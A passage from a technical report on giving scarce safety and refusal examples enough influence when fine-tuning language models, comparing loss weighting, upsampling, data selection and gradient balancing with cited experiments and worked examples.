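Here σ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the training labels, and λ is the effect of the weights. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is √R for distinctions among common classes and 1 for distinctions among rare ones. Without weights, λ is 1 and the rare distinctions take √R times as long to learn as the common ones. When the rare classes get √R times the weight of the common ones, both kinds take 1/√(R+1) of the time the rare distinctions took without weights. For a ratio of 99 to 1, this rule gives a weight of about 10, and the rare distinctions are learned in about a tenth of the time with no delay to the common ones. That weight is close to the 11 in the invented mixture. However, a linear network that sorts examples into classes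 is much simpler than a language model, so the figure is only a sensible starting value.

**Regularisation.** An L2 penalty adds a term for large parameters to the weighted loss:

L + μ·‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the parameters and μ for the strength of the penalty. This limits the slope, so the boundary can't return all the way to the middle. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments an L2 penalty preserved some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

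The penalty has to be strong. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves, for regression, that regularisation preserves a real difference between weighted and unweighted training only if it makes the model fit the training data significantly worse. The fit also worsens in the two-point example, where holding w at 2 keeps the boundary at 0.70 but the model only complies 65% of the time with the capability example it was trained on.

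**Heavier tails.** Wang and colleagues trace the fading to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially once an example is on the right side of the boundary, so a small shift of the boundary is enough to cancel any fixed weight. They replace this part of the curve with one that falls more slowly. For an example whose score z is on the correct side and at least β, the loss is

1 / (z − (β−1))^α

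With α = β = 1, this is 1/z. If we train the two-point model on this loss with a weight of 11, the boundary settles at (∛11 − 1)/(∛11 + 1), or about 0.38, and stays there however large w becomes.

In image experiments, Wang and colleagues improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. But their theoretical guarantee requires a weight of roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio, or about 970,000 for a 99 to 1 imbalance, and a mislabelled safety example with that weight would seriously harm training.

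**Larger margins.** Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, require the model to classify rare examples correctly by a wider margin. If class j has n_j training examples, its margin is

Δ_j = C / n_j^(1/4)

where C is a constant that the developer tunes. The loss subtracts Δ_j from the score of the correct class, so the model has to overshoot to get full credit. Treating the invented mixture as two classes, the safety margin would be 99^(1/4), or about 3.2, times the capability margin. In the two-point example this puts the boundary at 0.52. The method also has to fix the length of the vectors behind the scores, because a model free to inflate its scores would soon make any constant margin negligible.

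Cao and colleagues also found that weighting from the start produced worse features than ordinary training. They therefore trained without weights first and switched them on when they lowered the learning rate. They were training image networks from scratch, which may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that weights help most early in training. A pretrained language model already has useful features, so delaying the weights may matter less in fine-tuning.

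**Adjusted logits.** A logit is the raw score a model gives to an option before the scores become probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct the logits for how common each class is. If f_y is the logit of the correct class y and π_y its frequency in training, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ (π_y′/π_y)·e^(f_y′ − f_y))

The sum runs over the other classes y′. If capability examples outnumber safety examples 99 to 1, the ratio for a safety example is 99, so the model's logit for refusal must lead by an extra ln 99, or about 4.6, to reach the same loss. The developer can instead apply the correction after training by subtracting ln π_y from each logit.

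Applying this correction to refusals would make the model refuse far too many harmless requests. If the model gave refusal a 1% probability on a harmless request, the correction would raise it to 50%. The method is designed for equal accuracy on each class, as if half of all requests were harmful.

Wang and colleagues warn that fixed additions to the logits also have less effect as the logits grow, unless the developer stops training early or regularises. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) shows that once training error has reached zero, changing the margins requires a multiplicative correction. Early in training, however, the same correction can harm the rare classes.

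### Whether weights fade in language models

All these results concern classifiers. No published experiment seems to vary only the weight on safety examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when those examples make up about 1% of the data, so what follows is mostly inference.

Two features of fine-tuning help weights keep their effect. First, a language model can't fit most of its training text perfectly in a short run, so the loss on capability data stays substantial and the weights continue to matter. Second, SFT usually lasts only a few epochs. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.

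Stock refusals are the exception, because a model learns their wording so quickly that their gradient soon becomes too small for a weight to make much difference. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, a weight of 11 raises the token's gradient from 0.01 to 0.11, still less than the 0.2 for an unweighted token at 0.8. With the invented losses and gradient norms used earlier, and per-example averaging, a weight of 11 would raise the safety share of the gradient from 3.9% to 31% at the first update but only from 0.25% to 2.7% at update 1,000.

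A model may also be able to fit the decision to refuse or comply even though it can't fit the rest of the answer. In the training data, responses to harmful requests all have one kind of opening, and responses to harmless requests nearly all have another. A large model could separate the two kinds of request completely and then behave like the two-point example at those few opening tokens. Weighting would then help the model learn to refuse faster without changing which unfamiliar requests it ends up refusing. Different safety examples could change that, because they would lie in new places near the boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers.

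Work on language models outside safety suggests that loss weights do have an effect in training runs of practical length. *LaSeR* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learns to judge whether its own answers are right. Weighting the two classes of judgement reduced the model's bias towards the more common one and kept its reasoning accuracy high. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reports pretraining experiments on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. An adaptive rule settled on a weight of 2 to 3 for mathematics and did about as well as a fixed weight of 2.

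That adaptive rule would be a poor fit for refusals, because it would give them less weight than capability data at the start of training, when a developer trying to overcome dilution needs them to have more. The rule sets each group's weight in proportion to 1/√loss. In the same invented example, the loss on refusals falls from 2.0 to 0.1 after 1,000 updates, while the loss on capability data falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Refusals would therefore get 0.63 times the weight of capability data at first and 2.4 times later.

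*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which loss weights had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones. A weight tuned on a 1-billion-parameter model may therefore be too low for a 70-billion-parameter one.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closest to a direct test by varying the weight on a safety gradient during fine-tuning. Raising the weight lowered the harmful score from 4.40 to 3.40 but somewhat reduced performance on the main task. The method also alters the gradients in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of loss weighting. The same paper reports a much larger effect from the type of loss. With 20 safety examples, ordinary SFT on the target answers left a harmful score of 31.5, while training the model to match the full token probabilities of an already safe model lowered it to 3.50. One possible explanation is that a target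 answer gives the model only one correct token at each position, while the safe model's probabilities also show which alternatives are acceptable.

*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives some reason for caution about weighting only the first few tokens of a refusal, even though a refusal depends so much on its opening. In its experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, weighting whole sequences reduced forgetting, but weighting single tokens kept the model from learning the intended mathematics. However, most of those token weights had gone to 0 or 1, which is much harsher than multiplying the weights of five tokens by 11.

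A developer can check for fading fairly cheaply:

1. Train the invented mixture with weights of 1, 5.2 and 11, using the same data order and learning rate.
2. Measure attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal at five or six checkpoints in each run.
3. Compare the runs at every checkpoint, not only at the end.

If the ASR curves start apart but later meet, the weight has only sped up learning, and a longer run would have worked as well. If they stay apart, the weight is changing what the model learns. If ASR keeps falling on training requests but rises on new ones, the model is memorising and the weight is too high. Over-refusal also needs monitoring, because a weight of 11 pushes the model towards refusing in general about as much as raising safety data to a 10% share would, but without the variety of 30,000 more examples.

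### Learning weights for the capability data

A developer can also leave the weight of the safety examples unchanged and reduce the weight of the examples that undermine them. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that data selection is the extreme form of this, in which some examples get a weight of zero. In theory, a zero weight has a clear advantage, because the result that weights stop mattering applies only to positive weights. An example the model never trains on can't influence the boundary.

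Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every fine-tuning example by solving two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The outer one is to choose the weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on a separate set of safe data:

choose the weights σ to minimise L_safe(θ*), where θ* minimises Σ σ_i·ℓ(θ; z_i)

Here ℓ(θ; z_i) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on example i. In the full version of the algorithm, one copy of the model trains on both the safe data and the weighted fine-tuning data, and a second copy trains on the weighted data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second, that example probably conflicts with the safe data, so the algorithm lowers its weight. The main experiments used a version that needs less compute because it omits the second copy. The developer then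 ranks the examples by weight, keeps the top 80%, for example, and fine-tunes on those with equal weights.

Shen and colleagues tested this on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer over one from a model fine-tuned on all the data with equal weights. HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, Anthropic HH tests both helpfulness and harmlessness, and SlimOrca contains ordinary instructions.

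| Fine-tuning data | HEx-PHI | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random 80% | 56.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3 | 60.2 | 53.9 |
| All examples plus 2–3% safety data | 64.5 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
| SEAL's top 80% plus 3% safety data | 77.3 | 67.2 | 53.9 |

SEAL did better than adding a few safety examples, and using both was safest. But the test suited SEAL. Unsafe examples made up just under 20% of the data, so dropping the bottom 20% could remove nearly all of them and little else. The "safe" set consisted of 112,000 ordinary SlimOrca instructions rather than refusals, so the selector may have learned partly to recognise data that didn't look like SlimOrca. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data for another model, a random 20% improved safety by 15.2%, slightly more than the 20% SEAL selected (14.2% to 14.5%).

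Safety Optimal Transport, the method of *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), judges the dataset as a whole. It compares the internal representations that an already safe model forms of each example. Optimal transport measures the distance between two collections of data as the least total effort needed to turn one into the other. The weights are chosen to minimise

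(1−λ)·OT(weighted data, safe data) − λ·OT(weighted data, harmful data)

Minimising this objective moves the weighted dataset closer to the safe examples and further from the harmful ones. With λ = 0.5, the two effects have equal weight.

The experiments used 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful, and used 50 safe and 5,000 harmful examples as reference points. The method kept the 4,000 examples with the highest weights, then weighted the loss on those examples. The table shows how a language-model judge scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after fine-tuning on SlimOrca.

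| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness (lower is safer) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| SEAL | 0.361 | 3.792 |
| All examples, learned weights | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| Top 80%, equal weights | 0.205 | 3.834 |
| Top 80%, learned weights | 0.197 | 3.895 |

Dropping the lowest-ranked examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Keeping every example but weighting the loss helped much less. This may be a weakness of the particular weights rather than of weighting in general. The 5,000 learned weights add up to 1, so they average 0.0002, and the paper's formula, as printed, uses the exponential of each weight in the loss. That would give an example with ten times the average weight only about 0.2% more influence than an average one. A weight of 5 or 11 could still make a large difference.

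The results depend heavily on the choice of safe examples. When general safety data replaced the 50 examples from the same task, harmfulness rose to 0.543, higher than when all the fine-tuning data was weighted equally. The harmful training examples and harmful test requests also came from the same collection, so the gains would probably be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

*Antibody* (2026) sets the weights during fine-tuning instead of beforehand. The more likely the model is to refuse a request, the less weight the method gives to the answer in the fine-tuning data. The loss on harmful examples then stays high while the model learns the harmless ones. But a model that has begun to drift from its safety training refuses less often, so harmful examples gain weight just when they are most dangerous. The method therefore changes the earlier safety training, adding an objective that prepares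 the model to keep refusing after some harmful updates.

These methods mainly help when someone else supplies the data and part of it may be harmful, as when a company offers fine-tuning to its customers. A mixture like the invented one, with 297,000 ordinary capability examples, contains much less to remove. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless instructions, the model trained on the 90% that SEAL selected won 52.6% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, slightly fewer than the model trained on a random 90% (53.5%). Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, on top of 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full data, although a developer can reuse the ranking for every later run on the same dataset.

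## Repeating safety examples

Upweighting has no effect on a batch that contains no safety examples. Upsampling avoids this problem by drawing safety examples at a higher rate than they occur in the data. But a developer with only 3,000 safety examples then has to repeat them, and the model may memorise those requests without getting better at recognising others.

### Safety examples per batch

If a share q of all draws are safety examples, a random batch of 128 contains none with probability

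(1 − q)^128

In the invented mixture, about 28% of batches contain no safety data, which is roughly 650 of the 2,344 updates. Five or more such batches in a row should occur two or three times per pass. During those updates, only capability data change the parameters, and if the capability and safety gradients conflict, there are no safety examples to bring the safety loss back down.

| Safety share of draws | Batches without safety data | Average safety examples per batch | Showings of each safety example per pass | Updates per pass |
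|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 1.3 | 1 | 2,344 |
| 3% | 2% | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2,392 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2,442 |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 12.8 | 11 | 2,578 |

Making safety data 10% of the mix requires 33,000 safety draws alongside the 297,000 capability examples, so each safety example appears 11 times per epoch, or 33 times over three epochs. At 5%, almost every batch already contains a safety example, so a larger share makes sense only if the model needs more safety training overall.

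### The same average gradient with different noise

Suppose the natural safety share is p and the developer wants an effective share of q. Under upsampling, a random draw contributes the safety gradient g_s with probability q. Under upweighting, it contributes (q/p)·g_s with probability p. Both contribute q·g_s on average, but their mean squares (second moments) differ:

upsampling: q·‖g_s‖²

upweighting: p·(q/p)²·‖g_s‖² = (q²/p)·‖g_s‖²

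With p = 1% and q = 10%, the factors are 0.1 and 1, so the safety term's second moment is ten times larger under upweighting. (The safety weight here is 10 and the capability weight 0.91, which is the same ratio of 11 as before.)

The noise comes from the small number of safety examples per batch. Under upweighting, a batch has an average of 1.28 safety examples with a standard deviation of 1.13, so their total weight typically varies by 88%. Under upsampling, the average is 12.8 and the total weight typically varies by 27%. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, can also weaken upweighting, because batches with heavily weighted safety examples will often produce the longest gradients.

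Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that repeating examples (upsampling) is equivalent to giving them more weight in the loss (upweighting) when every update uses the whole dataset. When updates use random samples, upweighting gives noisier gradients, and the difference grows as upweighting replaces more repetition.

Their proof treats squared gradients as equally large in every group, which matters for safety data. If S and C are the average squared lengths of safety and capability gradients, the total second moments at a 10% share are

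upsampling: 0.10·S + 0.90·C

upweighting: 1.00·S + 0.82·C

Upweighting is noisier than upsampling only if S is more than one eleventh of C, which means that safety gradients are more than about 30% as long as capability gradients. In the earlier invented run, safety gradients started four times as long as capability gradients but were only 25% as long by update 1,000. If individual gradients followed those averages, upsampling would be less noisy than upweighting while the model was learning to refuse, but not afterwards.

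Li and colleagues tested upweighting and upsampling on translation from English, with 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian, so Romanian made up about 1% of the data. The variance of the gradient norm between batches was 2.25 with upweighting and 0.62 with upsampling. The model also learned Romanian faster with upsampling, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss. When French replaced Czech, heavy upsampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French.

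### Cooldown

To learn quickly without overfitting, Li and colleagues upsample early in training and then stop. They set the amount with a temperature τ, which gives a group of n_i examples the sampling probability

n_i^(1/τ) / Σ n_j^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 every group keeps its natural share, and higher values move the groups closer to equal shares. In the invented mixture, τ = 2 would give safety data 9% of the draws and τ = 5 would give them 29%.

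Their schedule, Cooldown, uses τ = 5 for the first half of training and τ = 1 for the second. They tested it on a language model trained on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, with 2,733 billion tokens of English available and 1 billion of Swahili. The table gives validation losses, where lower is better.

| Sampling | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 2.67 | 4.09 |
| τ = 5 throughout | 2.91 | 3.12 |
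| Nearly equal shares | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| Cooldown | 2.75 | 2.94 |

Cooldown gave the best result for Swahili but made English results slightly worse. In the translation experiments, upsampling early worked better than upsampling late. On the language-modelling data, lowering the temperature once worked better than lowering it in many small steps.

This evidence comes from language training and may not carry over to safety. Training on Czech doesn't push a model to stop translating into Romanian, but training on capability data may strengthen a general tendency to comply. If a run started with a 10% safety share and returned to 1% halfway, it would show each safety example about 6 times, compared with 11 if the share stayed at 10%. But the second half might undo some of the safety behaviour learned in the first. Dropping to 3% instead of 1% would be more cautious.

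Researchers have since focused on how many times a model can usefully train on the same scarce data. No published experiment seems to compare upsampling with upweighting on the same safety examples.

### How many repetitions data can bear

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from pretraining, where a common rule allows about four passes over the same data. However, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data, while the Olmo 3 team capped repetition at 4 to 7 passes.

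The four-pass rule applies when all the data repeat. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran over 2,000 experiments in which only a scarce dataset repeated while a larger one kept supplying fresh text. The best number of repetitions for the scarce data reached 15 to 20. They model the value of D scarce tokens shown r times as

D · (1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

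where r₁ is a constant fitted to the experiments. If r₁ were 5, showing 3,000 safety examples 11 times would be worth about 16,000 fresh examples, not 33,000. Showing them 22 times would be worth fewer than 18,000. The formula describes diminishing returns, but too much repetition can also make the model worse.

Other work found lower limits. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repetitions was around 5 for mathematics and lower for code, medicine and Wikipedia text, almost regardless of the amount of unique data. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that ordinary small models began to perform slightly worse at 8 repetitions. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, performed worse at 4.

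Fresh data may not always protect against overfitting. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with fresh web text, the papers did less damage as their share of the mix fell. Repeated code did the same damage whatever its share, perhaps because code resembles web text less. If so, fresh chat data might reduce overfitting to safety examples more than fresh mathematics would, but nobody seems to have tested this.

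How many times data can usefully be repeated also depends on the size of the model and the dataset. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit sooner, although they still reached lower losses. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that small datasets can be repeated fewer times than large ones. This suggests caution in repeating safety data, because 3,000 refusals of 60 tokens each contain only 180,000 tokens, while the smallest scarce datasets in Sedova and colleagues' experiments had 10 million.

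Experiments on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) have given conflicting results about repeating examples. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*) trained models on 5,000 examples of a customer's task for one to eight epochs. Loss on held-out examples was lowest at about two epochs. After that, task performance held steady or improved, but the models often got worse at following other instructions. In one case, the score for following precise instructions fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. For the same amount of training, 10,000 different examples always gave a lower held-out loss than 5,000 examples shown twice.

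*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from repetition when fine-tuning pretrained models on long worked solutions. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates with a batch size of one, and the scores are averages over two mathematics competitions and a science test.

| Different examples | Epochs | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 4B |
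|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

The gains stopped once a model had memorised its training answers, and the smaller model then got much worse. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which Olmo did for only 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. Repetition may therefore help mainly by teaching a convention. Refusals also follow a convention, but the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on a fixed refusal reproduced it within about 100 updates, so further repetition would teach them little more.

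Both studies repeated all the fine-tuning data, so neither shows how many times safety examples can be repeated when they are a small part of a mixture. Both found that held-out loss can rise while performance holds up or improves, so a developer who repeats safety examples should decide when to stop by measuring attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal on new requests, not held-out loss alone.

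### What the model learns from repeated safety examples

A model trained on the same burglary request 33 times may almost always refuse it but still help someone who asks how to steal from a warehouse. Comparing the attack success rate on training requests, rewordings of them and requests involving new kinds of harm would show how well refusal generalises.

Repetition also does not fill gaps in coverage. If none of the 3,000 examples is about fraud, showing them eleven times adds no examples about it. Such gaps may be why more safety data sometimes raised ASR in *DataRx*.

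Adding more safety examples with stock wording can increase over-refusal. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples for Llama 3.1 8B from 256 to 2,048. When the training answers contained only a statement of refusal, the share of XSTest's harmless but unsafe-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 48% to 16%. When the training answers contained only reasons, the share was 71% with both 256 and 1,024 examples. The added examples were new, but the refusal statements were still much the same kind of answer each time. Upsampling 3,000 stock refusals would repeat the requests as well as the wording.

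### Effects on learned features

Upsampling can also affect a network's features, the internal representations it uses to tell inputs apart. In 2020, Bingyi Kang and colleagues reported that they got their best image classifiers by training the whole network on the natural mixture, then retraining only the last layer on balanced data. The natural mixture seemed to produce better features, and balancing helped the last layer use them.

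*When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (Obuchi and Tanaka, 2024) studies resampling and reweighting in a simple model. Two classes form clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and a linear classifier must learn the direction that separates them. If the clouds are equally spread out and the decision boundary lies midway between them, the classifier learns the direction best without resampling or reweighting, however unequal the classes are in size.

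The result fails when one class is more spread out than the other. In that case, Obuchi and Tanaka found that the best weights favoured the tighter class if the boundary was midway between the two. When they instead chose the best boundary for each weighting, the weights hardly affected how well the classifier learned the direction. Capability data span mathematics, code and conversation, so they could easily be more spread out than harmful requests, and the theory gives no general reason to keep the natural share.

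Repeating safety examples probably poses less risk to a model's features in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because most of those features have already formed by the time fine-tuning starts. A developer who suspects that upsampling safety data is damaging capabilities can fine-tune on the natural mixture first, then add a short final stage with a larger share of safety data.

Leaving the imbalance alone also risks a failure called minority collapse, which Fang, He and colleagues (2021) identified in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They analysed a network's last layer, which scores each class with its own vector of weights, and limited the average size of these vectors and of the features. Rare classes contribute little to the total loss, so the best solution separates the common classes at the expense of the rare ones. Above a certain ratio of common to rare examples,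 the vectors for all the rare classes become identical, so the network can't tell those classes apart.

Fang and colleagues confirmed the prediction on photographs, using seven classes with 5,000 images each and three classes with fewer. The collapse happened at a finite ratio, close to the one their theory predicted. Below that ratio, the rare classes' vectors were already closer together than those of the common classes.

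The analogous failure for safety data would be a model giving the same stock refusal to someone planning an attack, someone in distress and someone who should get partial help and a warning. Suppose the 3,000 safety examples cover ten such kinds of response, with 300 examples each, and the capability data cover five skills, with 59,400 examples each. Each skill then has 198 times as many examples as each kind of safety response, and showing the safety examples 11 times reduces that ratio to 18 to 1. However, the theory describes classifiers trained almost to their optimum. A short SFT run stops far from that point, and a language model chooses tokens rather than one class per request, so we can't tell from these ratios whether a collapse would occur.

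### Alternatives to plain repetition

A developer can keep the number of safety examples per batch steady, without repeating any, by reserving **fixed safety slots** in every batch. At the natural share, one slot in every batch and a second in 28% of batches would use each safety example once. To raise the share to about 10%, the developer could reserve 13 slots per batch, but would then have to show each example about 11 times.

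Slots keep the number of safety examples in each batch steady, but a single example may be a poor guide to safe behaviour in general. The developer could give one example a weight of 14 to reach a 10% effective share without repetition, but the safety gradient in each batch would depend on that one request. With 13 slots, the gradient is averaged over 13 requests. It also helps to go through all 3,000 examples before repeating any, because with random draws some would appear only 5 times and others 17 or more.

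**Paraphrases and generated variants** can be used instead of exact copies of safety examples. *Safety for Whom?*, a 2026 paper on controlling refusals, describes a generator that turns each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a harmless counterpart to answer. The generator covers clear, borderline and mixed cases and rejects off-topic pairs. The main effect of training on these pairs was fewer refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs.

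In pretraining, *RePro* (2025) also reports a benefit from rewriting. For the same total compute, training on rephrased web text worked better than four passes over the best of the original text. Its smaller rewriting model took 698 GPU-hours to rephrase 72 billion tokens. At that rate, 3 million tokens of safety variants would take about two minutes of GPU time, so most of the work would be checking them. A careless paraphrase can make a harmful request harmless while keeping the refusal, which trains the model to over-refuse.

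Developers can also alter the copies automatically during training, which takes less work. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this method for ordinary text. Random changes are riskier in safety data, because a single word can determine whether a request is harmful. Paraphrases won't cover kinds of harm missing from the original examples, so the developer has to add examples of those separately.

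**Thinning the capability data** raises the safety share by removing other examples. Reaching 10% without repeating safety examples would leave only 27,000 of the 297,000 capability examples, which makes sense only if most of the full set is redundant. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples from 5,000 to 15,000, held-out loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, so removing useful examples hurts performance.

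The table compares ways to give safety data about 10% of the weight in the invented mixture, assuming that the loss averages over examples.

| Method | Showings of each safety text | Capability examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting by 11 | 1 | 297,000 | 2,344 |
| Random upsampling | 11 | 297,000 | 2,578 |
| Thirteen fixed slots | about 11 | 297,000 | 2,583 |
| Original and ten variants | 1 | 297,000 | 2,578 |
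| Thinning alone | 1 | 27,000 | 234 |
| Half the capability data, with upsampling | 5.5 | 148,500 | 1,289 |

A larger dataset can be more useful than a smaller one of higher quality. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of web documents, as scored by a quality filter, with a larger set of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one. A developer might likewise prefer 9,000 correct but less polished safety examples to 3,000 excellent ones shown three times.

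### Choosing a method

No experiment establishes a safe number of repetitions for safety examples in fine-tuning. Four showings over the whole run is a cautious starting limit, borrowed from pretraining. The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. If the current share is large enough and only the batches are uneven, use fixed slots at that share.
2. If the share is too small, collect more safety examples first, especially for kinds of harm that the data lack.
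3. If that isn't enough, repeat the existing examples in fixed slots up to four times. In one pass through the invented mixture, this gives a share of just under 4%.
4. For a larger share, add checked variants. Three versions of each example would reach 10% with fewer than four showings per version.
5. Thin the capability data if they contain many near-duplicates, and check that the affected skills hold up.
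6. Use upweighting if further repetition leads to memorisation, bearing in mind that the effect of a weight may fade.

Small trial runs need to repeat each safety example as many times as the full run does. Suppose safety data makes up 10% of the training mix and the full run shows each of 3,000 safety examples 11 times. A trial with all 3,000 examples but a tenth of the capability data would show each one only 1.1 times, so it couldn't reveal overfitting that would appear after 11 repetitions. Using 300 safety examples with 29,700 capability examples keeps the count at 11.

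*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that, in pretraining a model with 1.17 billion parameters, small trials with matched repetition predicted the best share of scarce data to within 10 to 15 percentage points, while unmatched trials were off by 70 to 85 points. Even a matched trial may lead to too many repetitions for a much larger model, because *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best count can change with model size. The final choice therefore needs a check at full size, with ASR and over-refusal measured at several checkpoints.

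## Balancing safety and capability gradients

Developers usually fix loss weights and sampling rates before training starts. Gradient-balancing methods compute the safety and capability gradients separately at each update and adjust how the two gradients combine.

These methods address two problems. The safety gradient may be so small that it hardly affects the update, or it may conflict with the capability gradient, so that learning mathematics or code raises the safety loss. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other.

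### Gradients of unequal size

Rescaling the safety and capability gradients to the same length corrects their unequal size, but it can give refusal examples the most weight when the model has the least left to learn from them. In the earlier invented run, with the loss averaged per example, equal length would require a safety weight of about 25 at the first update and 396 at update 1,000, because the safety gradient shrinks much faster than the capability gradient.

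Without rescaling, the longest gradient dominates the combined update. This would make sense if a long gradient meant that the model had a lot to gain from the data that produced it. Wu, Samanta and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested that assumption in reinforcement learning in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on code, number puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, drawing equally from each.

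For the largest model, the squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics, but code was among the tasks whose reward rose least. In a second mixture, made up of three mathematics datasets, the squared norm for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others. This is like training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times as high, although the model had almost stopped improving at arithmetic by halfway through the run. When Wu and colleagues drew more examples from the tasks with larger gradients, the average test score fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points.

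Rewards, prompt length and answer length did not explain why some tasks had larger gradients. Within a single task, larger gradients tended to go with faster learning. A developer can therefore use the norm of the safety gradient to track learning on the safety data over time, but comparing it with the capability norm doesn't show which data deserve more weight. The experiments included no safety task, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether these findings hold in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

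### What Adam already corrects

Most fine-tuning uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, both of which partly correct for unequal gradients. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. As a result, a parameter with small but consistent gradients moves about as far per update as one with large gradients.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that the choice of optimizer matters a great deal for rare data. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, ordinary gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on both rare and common words. They reproduced the gap with images by adding about 10,000 classes of five images each to the ten common classes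 of handwritten digits. Gradient descent learned almost nothing about the new classes, which made up half the data. The gap remained when every update used the whole dataset, so it doesn't come from rare classes being missing from some batches.

They explain it with a simplified model in which each class has its own parameter w, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. If the class makes up a fraction π of the data and α is the step size, gradient descent gives

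w after t updates = (1 − α·π)^t · w₀

With a step size of α = 1, a capability parameter (π = 0.99) covers 99% of the distance to its optimum in one update. A safety parameter (π = 0.01) still has 37% of the distance left after 100 updates, and a larger step size would make the capability parameter unstable. An extreme form of Adam uses only the sign of the gradient, so π no longer affects the update and both parameters move at the same speed.

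Real batches complicate this slightly because the number of safety examples varies. If every safety example in the invented mixture gave the same gradient for a parameter that only safety data affect, that parameter would move at about 75% of the speed of one with a steady gradient. Weighting the safety loss by 11 would not speed it up, because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which would also be 11 times as large.

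Safety and capability data share most of a language model's parameters, however, and Adam only sees the sum of their gradients. Suppose that for one shared parameter the safety gradient is −5 and the capability gradient is 0.1. At a 1% share the sum is

0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.049

Adam scales this small sum of the safety and capability gradients up to a normal-sized step, which lowers the capability loss but raises the safety loss. A loss weight does help here, because it changes the sum before Adam rescales it.

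Kunstner and colleagues also point out that with a 99 to 1 imbalance between two classes, slow learning on the rare class hardly affects the average loss. Adam's large advantage in language modelling comes instead from thousands of rare words that together make up much of the text. The average loss can hide slow learning on a small set of safety data, which is another reason to log the safety loss separately with any optimiser.

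### Removing the conflicting part

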